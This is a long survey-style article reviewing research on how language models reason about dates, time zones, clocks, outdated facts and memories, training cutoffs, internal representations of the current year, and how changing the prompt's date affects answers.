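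Test of Time, a 2024 benchmark, has harder, multi-step problems. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) reran it on some small models and got 66.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 32.0% for GPT-5-nano. These scores partly measure formatting, because the scoring program marks any answer it cannot read as wrong. GPT-5-nano beat Gemini on the paper's own time zone questions, so its 32.0% is probably a poor measure of its arithmetic.

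Tokenizers can also split a date in places that don't match its year, month and day. In *Date Fragments*, Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025) give the example of 20250312, which some models receive as the tokens 202, 503 and 12. The middle token joins the last digit of the year to the month. Using 6,500 test examples, they found that larger models reassemble the date earlier in the calculation.

The splitting matters more in some languages than in others. In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) translated 750 English questions into four other languages and wrote the dates in four formats, making 15,000 items. In English, models often answered correctly even when each digit was a separate token. In Hausa, where one model's tokenizer splits even the month name "Oktoba", heavy splitting coincided with low accuracy. The scores are mostly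 of historical interest. GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 62.7%, and it did worse in English (54.3%) than in Arabic (71.3%), although the Arabic questions were translated from the English. That gap is hard to explain by language ability and suggests some noise in the questions or the marking.

### Time zones and clock changes

It is 22:00 on 30 December 2025 in Honolulu. What will the date and time be on Kiritimati, an island in the central Pacific, 90 minutes later? The answer is 23:30 on 31 December, because Kiritimati is exactly 24 hours ahead of Honolulu.

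*When 1+1 ≠ 2* introduces CivilTime-Bench, a benchmark of such problems that also covers skipped and repeated hours, working days and week numbers. A program generated 10,000 of the test questions, and GPT-5 Pro wrote another 500 to resemble real requests. Three people answered the 500 independently and then settled their disagreements, which checks the answer key but doesn't provide a human score for comparison.

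On the 500 realistic questions, GPT-5-nano scored 73.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 57.8%. Four small open models scored between 10% and 28%. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and the prompting runs capped replies at 128 tokens, which left little room for intermediate steps. The strongest models of late 2026 would almost certainly do better.

Training small models on 60,011 further examples raised their scores on the program's questions to between 75% and 87%, but they scored only 37% to 45% on the realistic ones. Part of that drop may come from errors in the answer key. Of the 1,134 generated questions about ambiguous times, 964 have a stored answer that gives the same instant twice, which is wrong if the hour occurs twice. A model trained on the same program's output can learn to reproduce this mistake and be marked correct. For week questions, the generated set requires a label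 such as 2026-W49 but the realistic set requires a date, so a model that learned to give labels would fail all 25 realistic week questions. These faults explain some of the gap of 36 to 47 points, but probably not most of it.

Models can also fail to use a time zone that they can state correctly. In *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025), Llama 3 70B gave the correct UTC offset for 90% of places when asked directly. Models still did poorly on questions that combined a time with a place, because they did not use the offset unless the question asked for it.

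### Clock faces and calendar pages

To read a clock, a model has to judge the angles of two hands. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that many models instead tended to answer 10:10 whatever the clock showed. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 10:10 for 73% of real-world clock images, and GPT-5 for more than 20%, although few of the clocks showed that time. Advertisers usually photograph watches set to 10:10, so the models have probably seen that time far more often than any other.

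On ClockBench, a 2025 test with 180 clock images, people scored about 89% and the best model of the time scored 13%. Models did better on calendars. In a test by Saxena and colleagues from the same year, models looked at a full-year calendar and answered questions such as which weekday the 153rd day falls on. The best model got about a fifth of them wrong.

Newer models may read clocks much better. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026), a paper about generating images with precise angles, used GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 to check whether its generated clocks were readable. This use suggests that the models don't usually answer 10:10, but it is indirect evidence and not an accuracy score.

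### Facts that change over time

Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, report that a small Mistral model correctly named Nawaz Sharif as prime minister of Pakistan in 1992, but gave the same name when they changed the year to 1995, 2010 or 1970. Benazir Bhutto held the office in 1995, and nobody held it in 1970.

Researchers tested six models on thousands of dated questions and altered the dates in several ways. When a phrase such as "5 years ago" replaced the year, the models missed 28% to 50% of the questions they had previously answered correctly, even though every model could work out which year was five years ago. When the year was removed, they missed only 40% to 48%. More than half of the correct answers therefore did not depend on the year, and a model can do fairly well on such a test by giving the most famous answer.

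*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) is designed to test separately how well models recall past facts, notice that a supplied text belongs to the wrong period, refuse questions with impossible dates, interpret dates and reason about them. GPT-4o came first of 15 models with a score of 79.36.

The answer keys also go out of date. *It's High Time*, a 2025 survey of this field by Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, found that most datasets are static snapshots. If a 2024 dataset includes a question about who holds an office now, a model that answers correctly in 2026 can be marked wrong. FreshQA, a set of 600 questions, is one of the few datasets updated periodically.

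### Stale answers and needless repeats

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces TicToc, a test of whether an assistant can judge when to reuse an earlier result and when to look the information up again. For example, if a user asks again about the buy and sell orders for a stock, the assistant can reuse its first result after three seconds but should check again after three hours. The test has 76 scenarios, sorted by how quickly the information changes, and each conversation comes in three versions with different gaps before the last question.

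| How fast the information changes | Example | Typical gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (29 scenarios) | Members of the United Nations | 3 minutes, 3 days, 3 months |
| Moderately (25) | Hotel rates | 3 minutes, 3 hours, 3 days |
| Quickly (22) | Stock orders | 3 seconds, 3 minutes, 3 hours |

GPT-4o wrote the conversations from examples by the researchers. After filtering, 1,864 conversations remained, each with three different time gaps, for a total of 5,592 versions. At least five people judged whether the model in each version should answer directly or call the tool again, with two further options for people who were unsure. Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 versions on which people showed a clear preference. They report that people wanted a new call in 1,112 of these and did not in the other 1,904, though the paper's text swaps the score cut-offs for the two groups.

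The test measures agreement with these preferences:

$$\text{alignment} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of wanted calls made} + \text{share of unwanted calls avoided}\right)$$

A model that always calls the tool gets $\tfrac{1}{2}(100\% + 0\%) = 50\%$, and so does one that never calls it.

Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. Such a low score was almost inevitable, because the three versions of a conversation are then identical and a model can't tell a gap of three seconds from one of three hours. The topic gives little help, because the researchers matched the gaps to how fast the information changes.

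Even when Cheng and colleagues put the date and time at the start of every message, no model exceeded 65%. With the timestamps, most models called tools more often, whether or not people wanted a call. Models also made more calls in longer conversations, even when the elapsed time was similar, as if they were estimating elapsed time from the number of messages.

When the researchers added the elapsed time itself ("2 minutes passed"), most models did not improve and a few gained between one and four points, so subtracting timestamps was not the main obstacle. The written reasoning of the Qwen3 models suggests that models rarely used the time information they had when making the decision. Fewer than 4% of the reasoning texts contained a timestamp.

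A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little effect. A longer prompt with explanations, such as that wet soil cannot dry out in five minutes but will in four days, substantially improved OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but did little for most other models. Further training on the human preferences produced large gains in five small models, including on scenarios left out of the training. The skill therefore seems teachable, and models from 2026 may already be better at it than those in this study.

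The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models. The human judges saw all three gaps together, with a badge showing the elapsed time and instructions to pay attention to it. The researchers also discarded surveys from people who too often wanted a new call after a short gap but not after a long one. A model saw one version, with no hint that the test was about time. The score also treats an unnecessary repeat call and a missed one as equally bad. Checking a stock price twice usually wastes a second, while trading on a price from three hours ago can cost money. With a booking tool, the repeat call may be the worse error, since it could book a second room.

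### Appointments that have passed

An assistant can also check the time and then ignore it. In the main experiment by Su and colleagues, a user has booked, for example, a health check for 6 May, and the assistant's notes include reminders to fast beforehand and bring certain documents. The user returns on 5 June, after the appointment has passed, and asks how to plan the evening. The record doesn't show whether the user went to the appointment.

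One test changed only the time that a clock tool returned and kept the text the same. When the prompt left out the date, four of the five models together called the tool in 157 of 168 responses. The fifth, Qwen3-VL-Plus, called it in one of 42. When the clock showed one day before an appointment, all 40 responses in a matched comparison correctly treated it as upcoming. After the date had passed, 42 of 92 responses still treated it as upcoming, even though the model had just checked the clock.

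DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this mistake in 20 of 24 responses, and its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, made it in none of 21. Because models differed so much, an overall rate is a poor guide to how often any particular assistant makes the mistake. The problem may be disappearing as developers replace older models.

Su and colleagues examined 346 responses in which the model had the current date and its reasoning was visible. In 116 of them, the reasoning stated that the appointment had passed, but the answer still treated it as upcoming. The error was no less common after a four-month delay than after one month. When the researchers inserted the clock's result automatically, it rose from 18 of 93 responses after 30 days to 30 of 93 after 120 days.

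The test strongly encourages the error because the notes include an old plan to rest "tonight" and continue preparing the next day, and the user asks about tonight. DeepSeek-V4-Flash sometimes repeated that plan almost word for word. Real conversations contain such notes too, but the error would probably be rarer without one.

### Memories overtaken by events

What a user says later can imply that an assistant's memory is out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work every day and, months afterwards, mentions a broken leg. The assistant should infer that the user has stopped cycling, even though the user never says so.

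STALE has 400 such scenarios, which language models wrote and human experts reviewed. Each one hides the old and the new statement in a history of 50 conversations, about 150,000 tokens long. In half of the scenarios, both statements concern the same fact: a user lives in Seattle and later sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, the new statement changes one fact and thereby undermines another, as the broken leg does. The researchers then ask three questions:

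- A direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work.
- A loaded question takes the old fact for granted and asks for a maintenance plan, since the user rides every day.
- An everyday request asks for a commuting plan for the week and mentions neither the bicycle nor the leg.

The table gives the percentage of correct responses. The first figure in each pair is for changes to the same fact and the second for knock-on changes.

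| System | Direct | Loaded | Everyday | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but accepted the same fact in most of the loaded questions, which assumed it was still true. LightMem, a program that stores and retrieves memories for a model, retrieved the updated fact for 77.5% of the loaded questions, but the answer was still wrong in 99% of those cases.

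CUPMem, the researchers' own prototype, compares each incoming statement with stored memories and marks those that no longer hold. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. CUPMem still scored well below Gemini 3.1 Pro on everyday requests, and it relies on a fixed list of the kinds of facts that can change.

Some of the scenarios are debatable. In one, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat, and the assistant is supposed to infer that the user has moved away. But the user might be on holiday. The marking partly allows for this, since the assistant passes the direct question if it recognises that the old fact may no longer be true.

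STALE also tests the order of events more than the length of time between them. Its questions are set on dates when the new fact should still apply, so a model never has to decide whether enough time has passed for an injured leg to heal.

### What a calendar program fixes

A model should make almost no errors in adding dates or converting time zones if it passes the problem to a reliable program with up-to-date time zone tables. CivilTime-Bench did not test this, but its generated answers came from such a program. Some of those answers were wrong for ambiguous times, so these programs still have to be used carefully. A model that writes its own Python can make the same mistake that turned an eight-hour night shift in Paris into nine hours. A calendar program also cannot correct the error if a model misreads the hands in a photograph of a clock as 10:10.

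For the expired appointments, Su and colleagues supplied progressively more of the answer. The table compares matched responses and counts those that still treated the appointment as upcoming.

| What the researchers supplied | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Today's date in the user's request | 71 of 118 | 28 of 118 |
| The clock tool's result | 73 of 124 | 32 of 124 |
| A note with both dates that stated whether the appointment had passed | 73 of 123 | 0 of 123 |

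Most of these models could already compare two dates almost perfectly, so besides saving them a calculation, the note showed them which dates to compare. The researchers knew this in advance, but a real assistant may have dozens of dates in its notes and must pick out the relevant ones. Even with the note, 102 of 189 responses used words associated with completing the appointment, although nobody had recorded that the user went. That count includes cautious mentions, so it overstates how many responses assumed the user attended.

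In other cases, the model simply isn't told the time. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) tested models in negotiations with a real deadline. Some models knew only the total time allowed, while others were also told the time remaining at each turn. The updates changed the outcomes, but this is weak evidence that the models reason poorly about time, because a model without a clock cannot know how much time has passed.

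Ordinary code can handle any rule with a known expiry time. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose actions such as refreshing expired data. It chose correctly 98.9% of the time when the prompt included timestamps. They still recommend code for simple expiry checks because it is more transparent and reliable.

Many of the decisions in TicToc have no such rule. A calendar program can calculate that a hotel rate is three hours old, but not whether it is still valid, and the model may never call the program. The hotel's developers could return an expiry time with each rate for code to check, but nobody can set one for a user's habit of cycling to work.

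## Experiments on how models represent the current year

Researchers can infer what year a language model treats as the present from the year it states or from the verb tense it uses for a given year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, August 2026) compared the years inferred by these two methods. It found that they are usually close after training, but that most ways of changing one barely change the other.

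### Two measures

The declarative current year is the year a model gives when asked what year it is. Van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged the years in the replies.

The associative current year is the year at which a model's verb tense switches from past to present or future. To find it, the researchers gave each model the words "In [year] there" and measured the probability of each next word. "Was" and "were" count as past, and "is", "are" and "will" as present or future. Present and future are grouped together because English often uses the same form for both, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled".

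With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Year in the prompt | was | were | is | are | will | Past | Present or future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 46% | 27% | 7% | 5% | 8% | 73% | 20% |
| 2022 | 38% | 21% | 11% | 8% | 14% | 59% | 33% |
| 2023 | 25% | 13% | 16% | 12% | 26% | 38% | 54% |
| 2024 | 9% | 5% | 17% | 13% | 48% | 14% | 78% |

The associative year is the first year for which the last column exceeds the one before it. Here it is 2023. Other words account for the remaining 7 or 8%.

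### Estimating training cutoffs

The associative year is a fairly good guide to when a model's training data stopped. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured it in 13 base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. It matched the calendar year of the cutoff in four models, was one year off in seven and two years off in two, for an average error of 0.85 years. Eight of the nine wrong estimates were too early. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years, more than half of which came from OLMo2-7B, whose estimate was January 2029. The other 12 models had an average error of under five months.

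An older method, from *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), had an average error of 2.71 years on the same models. It uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and looked for the month whose versions each model predicted best.

That comparison is unfair to the perplexity method, which was designed to date a model's knowledge of one source. Five of the 13 models were trained on the Pile, a public dataset whose copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2020. The method gave that date for all five, which is correct for Wikipedia but counts as a six-month error against the overall cutoff of September 2020. For the other eight models, the estimates were about four years too early on average, probably because of old pages in the web data. One of them, RedPajama, had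 a Wikipedia copy from March 2023 in its training data but best predicted versions from 2019. The 2019 date may be more useful to someone who wants to know how stale the model's facts are.

The 13 models are also a weak test of the associative year, because all their cutoffs fall in 2020 or 2023. Always guessing 2023 would have given an average error of 1.15 years, not much worse than the associative year's 0.85. But the associative year separated the two groups, giving 2019 or 2020 for the older models and 2021 to 2024 for the newer ones.

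Both of these methods need the model's probabilities, but *LLMLagBench* needs only the model's answers to 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025. The questions were chosen so that their answers, such as the date of an actor's death, would have been hard to predict. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looks for dates at which the average score drops.

| Model | Cutoff according to the company | Cutoff according to the model | Drops found by LLMLagBench |
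|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Four of these five models gave an earlier cutoff than the company's. The company's date isn't always clear. *Re-Search* (2026) lists June 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B, not July. It also cites a behavioural audit that puts DeepSeek-V4-Flash's cutoff at July 2025, though the company's summary suggests about May.

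The early drops may not all reflect training. At least 13 models from nine companies have a drop in February 2023. The companies may have used similar web data that thinned out around then, or the questions may have become harder.

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) reduce that problem in *FinCutBench* by keeping the mix of questions the same every month. Their test has 200 multiple-choice questions on financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fit each model's scores with a curve that starts high, declines steadily and levels off low, then report when the decline starts and ends. Reporting two dates is more realistic than reporting one, because people keep discussing an event online for months. If a model's data stop soon after the event, they include only part of that discussion.

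### How training sets each year

OLMo2's training data are public, so van Adrichem and colleagues could trace where its two years come from. Its pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to continue text, uses a large general web collection in the first stage and a smaller, higher-quality selection in the second. Between the end of the first stage and the end of the second, the associative year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7-billion-parameter model. The associative year stayed fairly stable through later training.

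The declarative year (the year a model states) settled only after pre-training. At the end of pre-training, the smaller model's stated years averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across prompts. After supervised fine-tuning on examples of requests and good replies, every prompt produced 2023, the most common year in those examples.

The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with altered data to see whether the examples had taught the model the year or only how to answer. For one version, they removed every example that contained a number of 1,000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The resulting model consistently gave 2021, with an average probability of 19%. A control model trained on the full data gave 2023, with an average of 47.5%. For eight other versions, they shifted all the years by a fixed amount between −35 and +200. The stated year shifted by the same amount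 in seven cases and was one year off in the eighth.

Learning to answer requests was therefore enough to make the model state a consistent year. The years in the training examples determined which year it stated, and when the examples contained no years, the stated year came from something in pre-training.

### Swapping and disabling activations

To study how OLMo2-7B chooses a tense, van Adrichem and colleagues swapped part of its activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. A swap works like this:

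1. Run the model on "In 2090, there" and save the activations.
2. Run it on "In 1960, there", which would normally continue with "was".
3. During that second run, at the last token of the year, replace one component of the activations with its value from the 2090 run.
4. Check whether the next word changes to "is", "are" or "will".

The component is a single direction in the activations, so the swap changes only one number's worth of information. An optimisation procedure found a suitable direction in layers 4 to 22, using 20,480 pairs of prompts. Swapping along a random direction succeeded in only 14% of test pairs, the share in which the tense was not supposed to change. A swap tests whether the model uses a property, whereas a probe only reads the property from the activations.

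However, that number describes the year in the prompt, not the current year. In early layers, the swap also worked with numbers from sums such as "7 * 8 + 1945 is", where 1945 isn't a year. The experiment shows how the model gets from a four-digit number to a tense, but it doesn't locate a stored value for the current year, and the model may not have one.

The researchers also disabled parts of the model by setting their output to zero at one token across five consecutive layers. For the tense prompts, this had the largest effects at the year's tokens in early layers and at the final token in later layers. Models recall facts similarly, with early layers gathering information about a name and later layers using it to produce the answer.

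Van Adrichem and colleagues tried four wordings for the declarative year, including "What is the current year?" and "Date today:". The parts that mattered varied with the wording. The first token was often the most influential, even when it had nothing to do with time.

These results suggest two mechanisms but don't prove that there are two. The tense prompts all follow much the same pattern, while the declarative prompts vary in wording and include worked examples, so the prompts may explain some of the difference in results. The declarative test also tracked only the first three digits of the year, so it would have missed a change from 2023 to 2021. The declarative prompts had no equivalent swap because they don't contain the current year.

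### Attempts to change the year

Van Adrichem and colleagues then tried to move both years to a chosen target in the smaller OLMo2 model. They used system prompts, fine-tuning on shifted years and weight editing, which directly alters a few of the model's internal numbers to change a particular association. Each pair in the table lists the declarative year first and the associative year second.

| Method | Target 1988 | Target 2017 | Target 2029 | Target 2058 |
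|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt that states the target year | 1988 / 2022 | 2017 / 2020 | 2029 / 2029 | 2058 / 2030 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 1988 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2030 / 2029 | 2058 / 2050 |
| Weight edit for the declarative year | 1988 / 2023 | 2017 / 2022 | 2029 / 2022 | 2058 / 2022 |
| Weight edit for the associative year | 2023 / 1988 | 2022 / 2017 | 2023 / 2029 | 2023 / 2060 |

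The system prompt was "The current year is" followed by the target year. The fine-tuning data for the model in the first row included prompts of this kind. Across the 351 target years from 1900 to 2250, that model stated the right year 94.6% of the time. Its associative year matched the target only 1.7% of the time (2.0% in a later table) and was always between 2019 and 2030.

Other models varied widely. In Qwen3.5-27B, the prompt moved the associative year to the target in 53.3% of cases and the declarative year in all of them. In Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 1.1% and 100%. Size does not explain the pattern, since the prompt moved the associative year in 36.2% of cases in the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 but only 0.6% in the 4-billion-parameter one. The declarative year isn't always easier to change. In Gemma 3 4B, the prompt moved it in 23.1% of cases and the associative year in 39.9%.

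The 1.7% figure probably overstates the problem in ordinary use. Most of the 351 targets are decades or centuries from the training cutoff, while a deployed assistant usually has to adjust by one to three years. When the prompt gave 2029, the small model's associative year also moved to 2029. A test limited to the few years after each model's cutoff would be more informative about real assistants.

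Fine-tuning on shifted years moved the associative year forwards better than backwards. With a target of 2041, the associative year reached 2040, but it was 2020 for all four targets before 2020. However, for the 2041 and 2058 targets, the tense probabilities as a whole fitted the target worse than an even split between past and future would have.

The weight edits are the best evidence that the two years are separate. Across eight targets, the edit for the declarative year always produced the target year and left the associative year between 2020 and 2023. The edit for the associative year always came within six years of its target, usually matching it exactly, and left the declarative year at 2022 or 2023. These results show that each year can change without the other, but they don't rule out some overlap, because the researchers trained each edit on only one kind of sentence.

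### Tense and the model's idea of the present

Simple word counts produce much the same associative year as the model does. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted which verbs followed "In [year] there" in samples of OLMo2's training data. The counts gave an associative year of 2020 for the first training stage and 2024 for the second, close to the models' own results. A table of word counts contains no representation of the present, so a model could show the same switch in tense without having one.

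If the model compared events with a general sense of the present, its tense should also change when a prompt names an event instead of a year. The researchers tried 29 such prompts, including "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", for an event in 2026. OLMo2 favored the past tense throughout, even for events after its cutoff. This is evidence against a general sense of the present, but it is not decisive, because the model may not have learned when the later events would take place, and sentences that begin "During the…" are usually about the past.

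Putting the verb before the year was also inconclusive. In sentences such as "The mood was celebratory in 2023", the probability of both the past-tense and present-tense versions rose as the year approached the cutoff, then dropped sharply. This may mostly reflect how often each year appears in the training data.

In another test, models had to name the most recent winner or holder of each of 18 titles, such as the Nobel Peace Prize. Base models gave the answer current at their training cutoff 4% of the time and an older one 81% of the time. These answers therefore implied an earlier year than the models' verb tenses did.

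In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate the similarity of pairs of years between 1525 and 2524, and looked for the period in which neighbouring years seemed least alike. They reasoned that people distinguish times near the present most finely, so this period should be close to what the model treats as the present. It was 2024 for GPT-4o but 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, whose training data run to 2023. The ratings also depended on how many digits differed between the two years, and Li and colleagues caution that other factors affect the exact years found.

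The associative year is therefore best treated as a pattern in how models write about years, and calling it the year the model "believes" it is goes beyond the evidence. The pattern is still useful for estimating a model's cutoff, and using the future tense for a past year is a mistake whatever the cause.

### Effects on answers

Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test whether a gap between the two years makes a model's answers worse. They also did not test Gemini 3, so their results do not show whether such a gap explains why that model treated a correct date as fictional.

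Research on outdated facts gives some indirect evidence. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) found that LLaMa2's answers best matched the facts of 2019, even though its training data ran to September 2022. Fine-tuning it on answers from 2022, with no date in the questions, improved its score for that year by up to 62%. The model already had much of the newer knowledge but did not use it by default.

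Including a date in a question can also help a model give a more recent answer. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested four small base models on 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a new head of state or chief executive. They looked for cases where a model preferred the old name for an undated question and the new name for a dated one. These made up 4 to 10% of the cases where the model showed it knew the new name. Within this group, putting a date before the question produced the new name 61 to 81% of the time. That rate doesn't apply to outdated answers in general, because Hossain and colleagues selected cases where a date was already known to help.

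These results suggest that a date in the prompt can improve factual answers even in models whose verb tense it might barely affect. An associative year that is hard to change may therefore do little harm when the prompt includes the date. The obvious next experiment would be to measure both effects in the same model, which nobody seems to have done.

### Prompts that ask a model to ignore later knowledge

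Researchers sometimes want a model to treat an earlier date as the present. For example, they may want to use past events to test whether it can forecast share prices or elections, but its training data may include the outcomes. One simple solution is a prompted cutoff, an instruction to answer as if the model had no information from after a certain date.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested this on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B with three sets of questions:

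- Factual questions asked about something that later changed, such as who is president of the United States. The models switched to the earlier answer about 82.5% of the time.
- Word questions asked for a meaning that later changed. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should be the sound of a clock. The success rate was about 70%.
- Questions about knock-on effects required the model to ignore an event that the question did not mention. With a cutoff of 2018, the Tokyo Olympics should take place in 2020, because nobody knew that a pandemic would delay them. The success rate was only 19.2%.

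The 19.2% depends heavily on the scoring. Gao and colleagues counted a success when the cutoff changed the model's answer, so a model that had never learned of the Olympic delay would answer 2020 with or without the cutoff and count as a failure. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) kept only the questions that all its models answered correctly without a cutoff. With the same prompt and measure, GPT-4o scored 56.7%, compared with 14.4% in the earlier study.

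Asai and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which required the right answer for the chosen date and not just a different one. GPT-4o scored 50.5% on it. Its score rose to 66.4% when it first restated its cutoff and recalled a relevant fact from before it, but fell to 25.1% when it was prompted to think step by step. The researchers suspect that free reasoning brings up later facts. Yet models trained to reason did much better on the knock-on questions in the study by Gao and colleagues, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.3% and OpenAI's o3 scored 47.8%. The two results may be compatible, since the task is closer to playing a role than to forgetting, and training in reasoning could teach a model to work out what people would have expected at the time.

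Forecasting is a harder test because a model can use what it knows without mentioning it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some of the questions had been settled before every model's cutoff, and the rest after it. The score was the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better:

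$$(p - y)^2, \quad \text{where } y = 1 \text{ if the event happened and } 0 \text{ if not.}$$

A forecast of 90% for an event that happened scores 0.01, and an uninformative 50% always scores 0.25. The instruction removed only 48% of the models' advantage on events they could have read about. If it had worked fully, they would have done equally well on both groups of questions. This failure was hard to detect from the models' written reasoning, because more than 98% of it contained no reference to anything after the cutoff.

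Because the later questions might have been harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose cutoff they put around the end of that quarter, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September, scored a worse 0.204, although it forecast slightly better on events that neither model could have known about. This is good evidence of leaked knowledge, but it depends on DeepSeek's cutoff, and *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) notes that the company has never published one.

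A model trained only on text from before the chosen date doesn't need such an instruction. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* includes three families of models built this way, among them DatedGPT. Their developers still have to date every document correctly, because an old web page that has since been updated can contain later facts.

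## Experiments that change only the date in the prompt

In December 2023, many ChatGPT users complained that the chatbot had become lazy. Its answers seemed shorter, and sometimes it explained how to do a task instead of doing it. Some people guessed that the date in ChatGPT's system prompt was the cause. People often slow down in December, and the model might have learned this pattern from their writing.

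### The winter claim

Rob Lynch, whom CIO Dive identifies as head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task hundreds of times, with a system prompt that gave the month as either May or December. The average answer length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, across 477 answers for each month (Lynch's post doesn't give the unit). Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* put the difference at 5%. Using a t-test, Lynch calculated that a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in four million experiments.

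Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, objected that a t-test was invalid because the lengths did not follow a normal distribution. Van der Watt reports in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (2023) that a more suitable test found no significant difference. His objection to the t-test is fairly weak, because a t-test compares averages, and averages of 477 values are usually close to normal even when the individual values are not. The failure to find a difference matters more, but how much depends on the number of answers, which the article does not give. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of about 630, so a repeat would need roughly 140 answers per month to have an 80% chance of detecting the same gap. CIO Dive mentions that other users also had trouble reproducing the result.

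Even a reliable difference between May and December would have been weak evidence for a winter break, because Lynch compared two system prompts, and any two prompts may produce answers of slightly different length. A better test would have used many dates in every month and checked whether the winter ones produced shorter answers. It would also have graded the code, since a shorter program can be just as good.

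Users' impressions were even less informative, because other things changed along with the date. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced a new version of GPT-4 Turbo on 25 January, intended to reduce "laziness". A developer who switched to it and got fuller answers could not tell whether the improvement came from the model or the change of month. Fortune (2024) describes Reddit users arguing over whether older versions had been better or had only seemed better because they were new at the time.

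Companies can also change a service without announcing it. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations the same questions twice a day for 30 days. Three changes to the services shifted the answers but left little or no trace in the interface. On six days, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its training cutoff as August 2026 instead of January, and its other answers changed on exactly those days.

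Fixing the model version may not remove every such difference. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. They attribute roughly 20% of the variation in its scores to daily and weekly cycles, possibly because providers save computing resources when their servers are busy. But the evidence for these cycles is not strong. Each of the six they found moved the score by only about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce apparent cycles of about that size in a series of 693 averages of ten answers each.

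### Nine models on every date of 2024

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by running a model on their own machines and setting the date themselves. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (September 2026) did this with nine open models. They tested each model with every date of 2024, changing only the date in the system prompt. (The paper reports 365 runs for each model and dataset, although 2024 had 366 days.) When they repeated a date, they got identical output. A language model checked the questions and classified none as depending on the date.

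The table gives the difference between each model's worst and best date.

| Task | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (three tests) | 2.5 points | 6.1 points |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 7.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Writing Python functions (HumanEval) | 4.8 points | 7.3 points |
| Translation from English into three languages | 1.5 to 1.9 BLEU | 2.8 BLEU |

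BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and phrases it shares with a human translation. Translation researchers often report improvements of less than one point, so differences this large matter to them.

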